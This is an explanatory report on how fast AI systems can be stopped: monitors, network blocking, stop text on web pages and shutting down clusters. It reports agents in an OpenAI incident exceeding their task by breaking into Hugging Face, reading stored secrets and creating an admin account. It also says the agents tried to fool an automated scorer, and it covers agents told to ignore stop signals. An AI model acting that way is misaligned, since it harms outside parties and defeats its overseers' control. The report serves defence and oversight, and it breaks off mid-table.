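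OpenAI reports that the agents gained further access during the 5 hours and 34 minutes on 19 July, but it doesn't say how its responders divided that time between investigating and deciding. At 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48 they created a new administrator account, which lasted eight hours. An operator that waits until it is certain can lose the systems it needs for the shutdown. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and picked up access that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping only the model from the Hugging Face attack would have missed them.

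Finding every version took the longest after the alarm. A research model exists as a series of checkpoints, with further models derived from them, and different teams may be running several at once. OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop on 25 July, two days after staff had reported the family shut down. It may have been derived models that nobody had counted in the earlier halt. The checkpoint of 29 July is a clearer case, because it belonged to the family and staff had missed it for six days. Anthropic made the same mistake in its status notice, announcing a stop an hour before it was complete.

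OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a blunter measure. Immediately after the incident, the company paused inference by its most advanced models across its research clusters, for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. Such a pause doesn't require a complete list of the models involved, but it also stops a great deal of unrelated work. The company then had to review its workloads one at a time to decide which could restart, and many were still waiting in August. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause took to reach every machine.

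Neither case therefore shows how fast a developer could halt a model if it had to. Both companies' figures cover the time from an order or an alert to the first visible effect. The time between an engineer's command and the end of the last process falls somewhere within those figures, but neither company has published it. Anthropic's refusal of customers' requests also does not show that the model had stopped running inside the company. OpenAI kept its products available throughout its response, so its case does not show how fast it would withdraw a model that customers depend on.

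### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

In August OpenAI set itself two time limits. When its monitoring system detects worrying behaviour, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

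The second limit requires responders to justify letting a run continue. On 27 June they didn't see a reason to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to let the run continue, which they could not honestly have done because the alert was genuine. This assumes the system had given the alert its highest rating, which is far from certain for unusual network activity during a hacking test.

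Together the limits allow an hour, but the clock starts only when the monitor surfaces the behaviour, and the rules set no deadline for ending the last process after the decision. Stopping within an hour would still have made a large difference in July. On the 19th, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. At Hugging Face, the agents first obtained internal data at 04:38 on 11 July and posted live credentials to their message board 26 minutes later, so even a response that met both targets could have come too late to prevent the posting. But they did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines until 16:07, and a stop within the hour would have prevented that and the much deeper access that followed.

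The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's written reasoning, its use of tools and the order of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference, though the share varies a good deal between workloads. OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

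This is probably why the monitoring doesn't cover everything. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the July attack. For its more powerful Astra models, OpenAI also requires monitoring of all inference with tools. The rule doesn't cover models weaker than Sol, or ordinary inference by models below Astra's level.

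OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. This is a retrospective estimate. The company had reasoning monitors at the time but did not run them on these evaluations.

The estimate is plausible. A page would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July to come more than a day ahead. By then the agents had been reaching the internet for over two days and had built their message board, so there was plenty to detect. They were also candid in their written reasoning. In the messages and reasoning that OpenAI has published, agents say they have drifted from their task, and one says that attacking Hugging Face is arguably unauthorised. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried hard to fool the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

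But OpenAI used hindsight in its review of the incident to improve the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) on the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI has tested it on the incident that shaped it, and it could perform much worse on a different kind of attack. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that pages people constantly would also have paged them on 9 July. No one outside OpenAI has checked the claim. METR and Redwood's agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation, and they did not see its report before publication. The monitor probably would have flagged something before the breach. The lead of more than a day is less certain, and it is weak evidence of how early the monitor would catch agents that write down less of what they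 intend.

In late August, OpenAI described two systems it was still developing. One would terminate an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond within "a short period of time", which OpenAI has not defined. The other would find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or test, which should shorten searches like the one that took ten days in July.

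## How can a network refuse connections from AI systems?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face did not know who their operator was, so it could not ask the operator to stop them. Inbound blocking is meant for this situation because, unlike outbound blocking, it does not need the operator's help.

A network must recognise that a connection comes from an AI system before it can refuse it. Refusing is easier, because large networks can send a new rule to equipment around the world in about a minute. Recognition is much less reliable, and most methods work only on agents whose operators want them to be recognised. In an emergency, it may therefore be better to admit only known connections than to try to identify AI traffic, although this also shuts out many legitimate users.

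### What the bank can see

Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier example opens a connection to its company's bank. Each data packet the bank receives includes the internet addresses it came from and is going to, and a port number that indicates the type of service. Once the bank's server has decrypted the contents, it can also read which function the client wants, some text describing the client's software, and any login details. None of this shows whether a language model chose the action, because the harness, rather than the model, connects to the bank.

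| Method | What the network checks | Does the agent or its operator have to identify it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published address ranges | The source address, against a list from the AI operator | Yes | The agent can connect from an address that isn't on the list |
| Declared user agent | A line of text naming the client's software | Yes | Any client can send any text |
| Signed requests | A cryptographic signature, against a key that the operator publishes | Yes | The agent can leave out the signature or take a new identity |
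| Agent identity schemes | A credential from an employer, a user or a certificate issuer | Yes | Agents that never enrolled have no credential |
| Behavioural detection | Patterns in the traffic | No | It makes mistakes in both directions |

A list of an AI developer's IP addresses covers agents whose harness runs on the developer's own machines, but it misses the same model when its harness runs on a customer's laptop or a rented cloud server. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that these lists are also hard to interpret. A cloud company publishes the addresses it owns, and an agent's operator who rents some of them may publish those too, with little to show who is renting an address now. Blocking such an address could cut off whoever rents it next.

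The user agent is easier to read but also to fake. Even an honest operator may have its AI agent identify itself as the ordinary browser it works through, so that pages display properly.

### Signed requests

Meunier, of the internet company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are drafting a stronger method known as Web Bot Auth. It works like this:

1. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address it controls.
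2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature has to cover at least the name of the site it is contacting, and it carries a creation time and an expiry time. The request also gives the web address of the public key.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
4. If the signature matches, the site can treat the web address as the agent's name, and allow, slow down or block it.

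An impostor cannot use another agent's name without that agent's private key. A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at the agent's address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. If the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Agents can limit the damage further by also signing the page and the type of request.

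A site can block a name immediately, but an operator can't quickly make other sites stop trusting a stolen key, because the protocol has no way to revoke one. The operator can only remove the key from its published list and wait for each site's stored copy to expire, which would take up to a day with the settings in the draft's example. Taking the list offline would be worse, because sites have to keep their stored copies when they can't reach the list, so the agents' signatures would keep working. Without that rule, a brief fault at the operator would disable all its agents everywhere.

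The larger problem for blocking AI is that signing is voluntary. An agent can abandon one web address and set up another, and Meunier and Major say they designed the protocol for honest clients. A missing signature isn't suspicious either, because most requests, whether from people or machines, have none. The protocol is also still a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

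Other identity schemes tie the agent to someone who vouches for it. In February, Pauly (2026) asked another IETF working group whether to adopt a proposal with four ways of supplying the key behind a signature. One is a pseudonymous key, which lets a site recognise a returning client without learning who it is. The others include certificates and tokens that record delegated authority. Identity checks work best inside a single organisation, which can require every agent to enrol, whereas a bank cannot require this of a stranger's agent. MuleSoft advertises that once an operator quarantines an agent, neighbouring agents refuse its requests too.

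### Detecting behaviour

Behavioural detection is the only method in the table that does not depend on the agent's honesty. Cloudflare, whose servers handle traffic to other organisations' websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to be automated. The model uses about 60 traits of the request, according to Cloudflare (2025), and the company updates the file that defines them every few minutes because bots change their tactics. Each customer decides what to do with the score.

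The score measures automation, not AI use. A program that collects prices for a comparison site is automated but may use no AI. An AI agent that operates a real browser at a human pace may look less automated than that program.

A detector can also break. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare distributed a faulty version of its detector's file, more than double the normal length. Requests failed on the newer version of Cloudflare's software. The older version let them through but gave every one a score of zero, so sites with rules against bots would have turned away many real visitors.

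Traffic that an agent relays through an ordinary service is especially hard to recognise. If the agent sends an email through a large mail provider or works through a customer's own browser, the traffic reaches the receiving network with the provider's address or the customer's login. Blocking the whole service would mostly cut off people who have nothing to do with the agent. Some of the evidence that would identify the agent exists only at the relaying service, whose operator may have no reason to look for it.

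### Why a good detector blocks so many people

Suppose a network receives 1,000,000 connections, of which 1% come from AI systems. Its detector flags 95% of the AI connections and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The network blocks everything the detector flags.

| | From AI | From others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 |
| Let through | 500 | 980,100 | 980,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

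More than half of the blocked connections are not from AI. The detector blocks 95% of AI connections and only 1% of other connections, but there are 99 times as many of the others.

The result depends heavily on how common AI traffic is. If AI made up 0.1% of connections, the same detector would block 950 AI connections and 9,990 others, so about eleven in twelve refusals would be mistakes. If AI made up 30%, it would block 285,000 AI connections and 7,000 others, and almost every refusal would be right. Behavioural blocking therefore works better against many agents at once than against a single agent that generates little traffic. For nine in ten refusals to be correct when AI is 1% of traffic, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

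Just one of the 500 AI connections that get through may be enough for an intruder. If every attempt had a separate 5% chance of success, an agent would have a better than even chance of getting in within 14 attempts. Real errors probably aren't this independent, because an agent that resembles a human customer once will probably resemble one the next time. A detector that catches 95% of AI connections overall may therefore catch almost none from the agent that matters most.

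The bank can reduce the harm of wrongly flagging genuine customers by responding to a flag with something milder than a refusal, such as a telephone check before a large payment. The check delays a genuine customer by a few minutes and still hinders an agent that has only a stolen password. It is less useful against an attack that involves only reading data quickly.

### Where to refuse

A host firewall is software on the protected machine that drops packets based on their addresses and ports. It can restrict a database to the three servers that need it, and it stays in place if an outer barrier fails. But staff have to update it on every machine, and unwanted traffic has already crossed the network before the firewall can drop it.

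An application gateway stands in front of a service and reads the decrypted requests. It is the most precise place to refuse AI traffic because it can use any of the recognition methods and apply different rules to different actions. A bank's gateway, for example, could let an unfamiliar agent read the opening hours but not make a payment. A gateway protects only the services whose traffic passes through it.

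A content delivery network does the same job for many organisations at once. It answers visitors from its own servers around the world and passes on the requests it can't answer. Cloudflare, one of the largest, estimates that about 20% of websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer's new security rule reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for making its network more reliable.

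A Cloudflare outage on 5 December 2025 provides the best public timing of such a change (Cloudflare, 2025). To turn off an internal testing tool, engineers used a kill switch that disables faulty firewall rules. They deployed the change at 08:47 UTC, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48. They had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule that calls up another set of rules, and this triggered a programming error that nobody had noticed for years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic returned errors for roughly 25 minutes.

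Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and the reversal took another minute to spread. Diagnosing the problem took far longer than rolling out the fix. An emergency block could fail in the same way if it were first used on a particular type of rule during a real attack.

Some of Cloudflare's remedies could make an emergency block slower or weaker. The company planned to switch to releasing configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software, by the end of March 2026. Cloudflare argues that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary". An attack by hundreds of agents is a plausible exception, so it would still be useful to have a fast way to release rules that engineers have already tested. The company also planned to make more components fail open, which means they pass traffic without scoring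 it when something breaks. That makes sense for a shop, which loses money when its site is down. A utility might prefer components that fail closed, blocking traffic instead, and Cloudflare expected to let customers choose for some services.

The November outage also disabled the bot test that Cloudflare's login page relied on, so customers who weren't already logged in and had no access token couldn't change their settings, whether to tighten their rules or undo them.

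### Refusal by internet providers

Internet providers can drop packets before they reach the protected network at all. They do this through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to tell one another which addresses they can reach. Kumari and McPherson (2009), in *Remote Triggered Black Hole Filtering with Unicast Reverse Path Forwarding (uRPF)*, describe how a provider can use it to spread a block:

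1. In advance, engineers give each router at the edge of the network a discard route, which leads nowhere. The router throws away any packet that it sends along this route.
2. During an attack, one router announces the address to be blocked, with a tag that the others have instructions to recognise.
3. The other routers assign that address to the discard route and drop the packets.

The simplest form, remotely triggered blackholing by destination, discards all traffic addressed to the victim. Operators use it when a flood of traffic threatens to overwhelm other customers as well. It takes the victim offline, which is usually what the attacker wanted, so a bank would rarely choose it against AI agents. It makes more sense for a single server when keeping it online would do more harm than disconnecting it.

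Blackholing by source is more useful here. The router looks up the route back to a packet's source address and drops the packet if that route is the discard route. This affects both open and new connections. But the provider drops all traffic to and from the address, including traffic that has nothing to do with the bank. If the address belongs to a cloud service that many companies share, they all lose contact with the provider's customers.

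Engineers designed this method after attacks on large hosting companies in February 2000. Kumari and McPherson report that it had to send a list of more than a thousand blocked addresses to over 60 routers within 60 seconds, but they give no measured time. They explain that the method uses routes instead of filter lists because most routers can forward packets much faster than they can filter them, and can hold many more routes than filter entries.

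A customer generally can't trigger a source block. Kumari and McPherson advise providers not to accept the announcements that trigger one from customers or neighbouring networks. This advice is reasonable because a customer with this power could cut a competitor off from the provider's whole network. The bank therefore has to reach someone at its provider and persuade them, which could take far longer than the 60 seconds.

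Providers originally had different ways of requesting a blackhole. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) describes a common tag for asking a neighbouring network to discard traffic to an address. The tag works only by destination, normally for a single address, and each network decides whether to honour it. Directly connected networks must agree beforehand to use it, and the receiver should accept it only for addresses the sender has the right to announce. Otherwise, an attacker could tag someone else's address and take it offline. The host of a runaway cluster could tag the cluster's own addresses, which would stop agents there from receiving replies through neighbours that honour the tag, but the agents could still send packets out.

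Networks can control traffic more finely by sending each other filtering rules. *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules* (Loibl, Hares and colleagues) defines a format for doing this through BGP. A rule can combine the source and destination addresses with the port, the packet length and other details from the packet's header. The router can then discard the matching traffic, slow it down or divert it. For example, a bank could ask its provider to discard packets from a block of 256 addresses to its payment server on the port for encrypted web traffic. Those addresses could still reach the rest of the bank's network and everyone else. *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules for IPv6* (Loibl, Raszuk and Hares) extends the format to the newer, longer internet addresses.

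These rules also make it safer for a provider to accept filtering requests from a customer. By default, a router accepts a rule from another network only if the rule names a destination and comes from the network that supplies the best route to that destination. The bank can therefore restrict only traffic to itself. Loibl and colleagues reason that such a request can't do much harm, because the bank would have dropped the packets on arrival anyway. They don't say how long the rules take to spread. The rules travel by the same protocol as blackhole routes, but they use the routers' filtering capacity, which limits how many a provider can apply.

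None of these mechanisms can identify an AI system. Routers read packet headers, but the user agent, the signature and the rest of the request are encrypted inside the packet. A provider therefore needs a list of addresses from someone who has already identified the traffic as coming from AI systems, and an agent that moves to a new address avoids the block until someone updates the list.

### Admitting only known connections

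An emergency allowlist lets the bank block unknown AI agents without having to recognize them. The bank decides in advance which connections it must keep, such as those from other banks, card networks, its own branches and its regulator. When the alarm comes, it refuses all others, whether they come from agents or people.

In the example of 1,000,000 connections, if 700,000 of the 990,000 that don't come from AI are on the list, the bank refuses the other 290,000, about 29 times as many as the detector wrongly blocked. It also refuses all 10,000 AI connections, provided that none comes through a listed party. But an agent that has taken over a supplier's server, or that acts through a customer's account, gets in as the supplier or the customer, so the bank still needs to limit what each listed party can do.

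The more strangers a service has to serve, the more an allowlist disrupts it. A power station's control system should accept connections from only a handful of machines, so its operator can leave the allowlist on permanently. A bank's connections to other institutions are nearly as predictable. Its retail customers are harder to list because home and mobile addresses change, so the bank would have to admit them by a device or credential it has already registered. New customers, and people who have just lost their phones, would have to call or visit. A hospital can't list the public, but it can keep a simple information page open to everyone and put patient records behind the allowlist.

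Signed requests are much more useful with an allowlist than with a blocklist. An agent can avoid a blocklist by leaving out its signature, but a site that admits only signatures it knows will refuse the unsigned request. Web Bot Auth lets the site ask the client to sign the request when refusing it. A bank could list the few agents that its business partners depend on and refuse all others. The remaining weakness is a stolen key, but the bank can remove that agent from its list without waiting for the operator to act.

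The bank has to prepare the list before an emergency, because staff who write it during an attack will probably forget a connection the bank itself needs, such as the one they use to manage the gateway. Staff could find many of these omissions by running a trial in which the gateway records the connections it would have refused but lets them through. The bank can also limit disruption by applying the list only to payments and administrative functions and leaving its public pages open.

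### Serving the agent a reason to stop

An agent that is refused a connection can still try another network. The external kill switch mentioned earlier is meant to stop the agent itself, using text on a web page the agent visits. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to measure how often this works.

The benchmark gives web agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data. The requests use ten known methods for getting around a model's safety training. The agents browse copies of websites in a closed test environment, and the researchers place the stop text on the second page each agent visits. The main score is the share of agents that halt as soon as they encounter the text and before doing anything harmful. It excludes agents that refused the task before reaching the text.

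Lee and colleagues tested Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6 in three setups: an ordinary text agent, an agent that can also see images of the page, and an agent whose operator has told it to ignore any stop signals it reads. They also tested an "uncensored" Qwen model with its safety training removed.

The paper compares four kinds of text: a handwritten command to stop, a legal notice that cites computer-misuse laws, a string of characters that an algorithm optimised to make a different model refuse, and AutoGuard. For AutoGuard, one language model wrote candidate texts, others tried them out and scored them, and an algorithm chose the text that worked most widely. The AutoGuard text is meant to convince the agent that its task is illegitimate, whereas the handwritten text simply orders it to stop.

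The benchmark also includes 250 harmless tasks, to see whether the text stops legitimate agents. The researchers ran these only on GPT-5.2.

| Text on the page | Harmful agents halted, average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

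The highest single halt rate was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against the version of Grok-4.3 that could see images. This shows that the method can work, but a site cannot choose which models visit it, so the averages are a better guide. Across all four texts, GPT-5.2 halted 46.2% of the time and Gemma4 only 8.9%. Gemma4 was also the least likely to stop when there was no text, completing 99.5% of the harmful runs.

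Agents were much harder to stop when a hostile operator had told them to ignore stop signals. AutoGuard's average success rate fell to 16.4%, and the handwritten command's fell to 7.7%. AutoGuard still halted the uncensored model, whose safety training had been removed, in 39.5% of runs. The legal notice halted it in only 0.2%, presumably because removing the training also removed the model's tendency to respect the law.

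The handwritten command has a serious drawback because it would stop nearly every legitimate shopping assistant and booking agent that read it. A site that displayed it might as well refuse those agents at the gateway. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on pages where an agent could do the most harm, such as account settings, payments and bulk downloads. That would spare agents that only read public pages, but an agent paying a genuine bill would still encounter it.

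The test's halt rates are higher than a real site could expect. Every agent that reached the second page received the text, but a real agent might never open the right page, or might cut the text when it shortens the page to save space. The researchers ran each combination once, so small differences, such as the one between AutoGuard and the handwritten command, mean little. They also recorded whether agents stopped, but not whether those that continued caused harm. All the agents worked through websites, and an agent that attacks servers directly might read very little that the victim has written. GPT-5.2 is also older than both models in OpenAI's July incident.

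This method may become even less effective as agents become more secure. The stop text is a form of prompt injection used for a good purpose, and developers are trying to make agents resist prompt injection. An agent that ignores a thief's hidden command to send money may also ignore a bank's hidden command to stop.

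## Can a large computing cluster be halted within minutes?

A large cluster can probably be halted within minutes of an order to stop it. Published tests suggest that a prepared operator could stop nearly all the work on a 100,000-machine cluster in about two to five minutes. It usually can't be halted within minutes of the harm starting, because noticing the problem and deciding what to do take much longer than stopping the machines. No operator appears to have published results from a timed emergency halt of a full-size AI cluster, so the evidence comes from scheduling tests, hardware failures during training, and outages at companies that run computers on a similar scale.

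### The latency budget

The time a shutdown takes is the sum of six terms:

total time = detection + decision + authentication + transmission + execution + confirmation

Detection lasts from the start of the harmful activity until an alarm reaches someone who can act on it. Decision lasts until that person chooses to stop the cluster. Authentication checks that the order is genuine, transmission carries it to the machines, and execution stops the work. Confirmation verifies that the work has stopped.

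Suppose agents running on a 100,000-machine cluster begin attacking other companies, and the operator wants to stop them within ten minutes. Every allowance in this table is an assumption. The last column gives a rough estimate of how long each term takes in practice.

| Term | Allowance | What it assumes | Usual scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 min | A monitor recognises the attack almost at once | Minutes to days |
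| Decision | 4 min | Staff on call are awake and need nobody else's permission | Minutes to hours |
| Authentication | 30 s | Two of them approve the order with security keys they have to hand | Seconds to minutes |
| Transmission | 10 s | The order passes through three levels of controllers, with time for retries | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Execution | 2 min | Programs get 30 seconds to exit before a forced stop | Milliseconds to slow a chip, minutes to end a cluster's jobs |
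| Confirmation | 1 min 20 s | Machines report back automatically | Seconds for most machines, days for a missing one |
| Total | 10 min | | |

Detection and decision take up six of the ten minutes, even though the table's estimates for both are optimistic. OpenAI took more than five hours between its alert and the first stops in July, and its new 30-minute rules could take up an hour on their own. Getting the order to the machines in one second instead of ten would save only 1.5% of the ten minutes. Staff can save more time by overlapping the steps, for instance by blocking new jobs while they are still investigating.

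Computers can respond in milliseconds if people have made the decision beforehand. *GridPilot* (Constantinescu and Atienza, 2026) describes a controller that lowers the power use of AI chips when the electricity grid needs help. A small program on its own processor core receives the grid's signal in about 1 millisecond, looks up the new power limit in less than 0.05 milliseconds, and sets it on the chips in about 5 milliseconds. The chips then take about 90 milliseconds to settle. The median total was 97 milliseconds, and the slowest of 90 trials took 101.

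The program achieves this by bypassing the controller's ordinary software, which took more than 250 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases. Constantinescu and Atienza tested only three chips of an old type, which slowed down rather than stopped. The design would still suit a kill switch if its operators decided in advance which signals should trigger it.

### How a stop order spreads

If one controller contacted 125,000 machines one at a time, and each message took 10 milliseconds, the last machine would get the order after almost 21 minutes. Large clusters avoid this by passing messages down a tree. The central controller contacts 50 others, each of those contacts 50 more, and so on:

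- Level 1: 50 machines
- Level 2: 50 × 50 = 2,500 machines
- Level 3: 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 machines

If each machine relays the halt order to 50 others, one at a time, at 10 milliseconds a message, each level takes half a second, and the order passes through three levels in about 1.5 seconds. Slurm, a scheduler many research clusters use, relays messages this way. An older guide to Slurm lists a default of 50 contacts per machine, enough to reach more than 2,500 machines in two hops.

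However, one failure near the top can cut off many machines. If a level 1 controller is down, 2,500 machines at the bottom of the tree never receive the order. Controllers therefore need to report any machine they couldn't reach, so that the level above can try another route.

Replies are harder to handle than orders because they all go to the same place. The *Large Cluster Administration Guide* from SchedMD, which develops Slurm, warns that when a large job ends, its machines can all send messages to the central controller at once. Slurm can spread these messages out to avoid losing any, but this would delay confirmation. Alternatively, each controller can add up the replies from below it and send a single total, so the centre receives 50 messages instead of 125,000.

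Engineers can find some of these bottlenecks without stopping a real cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool Meta built to imitate a very large training run on ordinary processors. Using it, engineers found that the software for agreeing which groups of chips were healthy would take 9 seconds with 100,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip). They cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later matched that figure. An operator could rehearse a stop order in the same way, although the imitation wouldn't reveal faults in the chips themselves.

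### Four ways to stop the work

**Cancelling the jobs** is the most orderly method. The scheduler signals each program to exit, waits, and then forces it to end. In a log in SchedMD's *Job not ending with signals*, Slurm waited about 30 seconds between the signal and the forced end. This wait happens on all the machines at once, so it need not be longer on a larger cluster.

Kubernetes, another common system for running software on clusters, relies more on its central control plane. *How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) describes Google's test of Kubernetes on an experimental cluster of 130,000 machines. To make room for more important work, the system removed programs from 39,000 machines in 93 seconds. At that rate, clearing 100,000 machines would take about four minutes, twice the allowance in the ten-minute example. The cluster was also starting new programs, so stopping programs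 alone might be faster. But Google used simulated workloads, which may have stopped more easily than a real training run would.

**Saving a checkpoint before a halt** preserves the progress of a training run. *TierCheck*, a 2026 paper on faster checkpointing, timed three existing systems on models with 40 billion parameters and found that they took between 11.5 and 20 seconds to write a checkpoint to storage. That delay would often be acceptable, but a much larger model could take longer.

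Stopping without a checkpoint loses all training progress since the last one. The Meta system normally saves to permanent storage every 100 training steps, and each step takes about 20 seconds, so an immediate stop could lose up to 33 minutes of work, or about 55,000 GPU-hours on 98,000 GPUs. This loss is large but tolerable in an emergency, since Salpekar and colleagues report that something fails about every 18 minutes on a cluster of this size, and operators already plan for interruptions.

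Saving a checkpoint also means letting the suspect program run a little longer and relying on it to write the file. An operator who chooses to save should therefore set a deadline after which the machines stop, whether or not the save has finished. During inference the weights don't change, so there is no training progress to save.

**Isolating the network** is the fastest way to protect outsiders, though the agents can keep computing. The operator has to leave open the connection that will carry the remaining stop orders. Cutting off the cluster's storage before cancelling its jobs is also risky, because a program waiting for network storage may not respond to a forced stop. Thousands of programs could be left in that state.

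**Stopping the hosts** by shutting down or resetting the machines ends everything on them, including programs that the scheduler doesn't know about. It is also the hardest method to recover from. When part of a Google data centre in London lost power on 20 October 2026, many storage devices shut down abruptly and needed repair, according to Google Cloud (2026). Power returned to the data halls at 08:20, but it took until 13:08 for 99.5% of the site's virtual machines to be healthy. (A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one.)

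The London outage also showed how easily work can resume after a halt. Google's data-processing service began sending new batch jobs to other sites within about a minute of the failure. Twenty minutes after the power returned, the cluster's own managers started rescheduling jobs. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* warns of the same problem in finance, where firms design their systems to survive the loss of a data centre. The operator therefore has to block transfers to other sites as well as clear the queue.

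Stopping only part of a cluster is becoming less effective. In most large training runs, every GPU has to work, and a single failure forces the whole job to restart from a checkpoint. Meta's newer design divides the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs. Each group trains its own copy of the model and regularly shares its updates with the others. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately killed one group, the others paused for about three minutes and then continued without it. A stop order that missed one group could leave a smaller training run going, so the operator has to cancel the whole job.

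Some of those three minutes came from safeguards that could also affect a deliberate halt. The system waited 60 seconds before it treated the silent group as dead. Another 45 seconds came from equipment that prevents abrupt changes in the cluster's power use, because these can harm the electricity supply. Halting every GPU would cause such a change, so engineers need to check beforehand that the equipment wouldn't delay the halt.

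If agents are attacking other networks, the best response is probably to close outside connections and block new jobs immediately, cancel running jobs with a 30-second limit, and then shut down any host that hasn't confirmed the cancellation. If the danger is a training run with no outside contact, the operator usually has time to save a checkpoint.

### The last ten machines

A few machines will probably miss the order. Suppose each of 100,000 machines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to act on it, independently of the others. The expected number still running is:

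100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

The operator could add a second way to stop each machine, such as a small separate computer inside it that can switch it off. If this fails 1 time in 1,000, and its failures have nothing to do with those of the first method, the expected number becomes:

100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

On average, only about one shutdown in a hundred would leave a machine running.

A machine that keeps running after the rest of the cluster halts can matter more if it was used for inference rather than training. A training machine can't do much without the others, but an inference machine may hold a complete working copy of a smaller model. If an agent's harness can still reach that copy, the agent can continue.

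Real stragglers often have a mundane cause. SchedMD's support staff explain that a program waiting for network storage can fail to respond even to a forced stop. Slurm, the scheduler, keeps trying for a set time, then closes the job in its records and gives the machine no new work. Xaver and Abele (2026) discuss the same problem in *cgroup/v2*, an exchange on Slurm's mailing list. The stuck program does little harm, because it isn't computing and normally ends once the storage responds. But Slurm can list a job as finished while part of it still exists.

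A lapsed health record doesn't prove that a machine has stopped, either. In Google's 130,000-machine test, each machine renewed its record about every ten seconds, for a total of about 13,000 renewals a second. A machine whose record lapses may have stopped, or it may have lost contact and still be running. The operator needs a measurement from outside the machine, such as its power use, to tell which.

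### Faults that defeat both stops

The figure of 0.01 depends on the two methods failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that in one case out of ten, whatever blocks the first method also blocks the second. The expected number of stragglers that survive both is then about 1 of the ten, a hundred times higher. Making the second method a thousand times more reliable would barely help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

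A cluster that averages few stragglers can still have a small chance of not halting at all. If machines never failed individually, but an expired certificate made all 100,000 reject the order once in 10,000 shutdowns, the expected number of stragglers would still be ten. But the operator would see no stragglers in 9,999 of those shutdowns and a complete failure in the other. The operator would learn very little about this risk by testing a few machines at a time.

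The London outage is an example of a shared fault. The site had two controllers that could start its backup generators. It also had two main power feeds, but engineers had disconnected one for repairs. When a cable fault cut the other, both controllers should have started the generators. But both ran the same logic and relied on the same sensors, which were on the wrong side of an open circuit breaker and still detected voltage on the disconnected feed. Neither controller acted, and the servers lost power about seven minutes later, when the batteries ran out. Staff had tried to switch the supply remotely, but the same reading blocked that too.

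A second stop therefore adds much less protection if it uses the same software, passwords, network or sensors as the first. Operators should test the second stop with the first disabled. Google's repair plan for London includes full tests in which staff cut the active power feed and check that the generators start.

### What happened when Google and Cloudflare changed everything at once

Google and Cloudflare run systems that can almost immediately change how machines around the world behave. In 2025 this speed helped turn small mistakes into global outages, and the companies' reports show how long it took to reverse them.

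Google used an emergency switch during its outage of 12 June 2025. According to Google's report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), someone added a policy with blank fields to a database that Google copies worldwide within seconds. In every region, the blank fields crashed the program that checks requests to Google's cloud services. The developers had supplied a "red button" to turn off the faulty part of the program. Engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten, but the button wasn't ready to use until about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout took until minute 40. Google doesn't explain why an existing switch needed so much preparation.

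Cloudflare's faults in November and December, described earlier, spread just as quickly. In a fourth case, in May 2025, a faulty change left some of Google's virtual machines stuck while shutting down, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025).

| Outage | Fault to alarm | Alarm to start of fix | Rolling out the fix | Start to full recovery |
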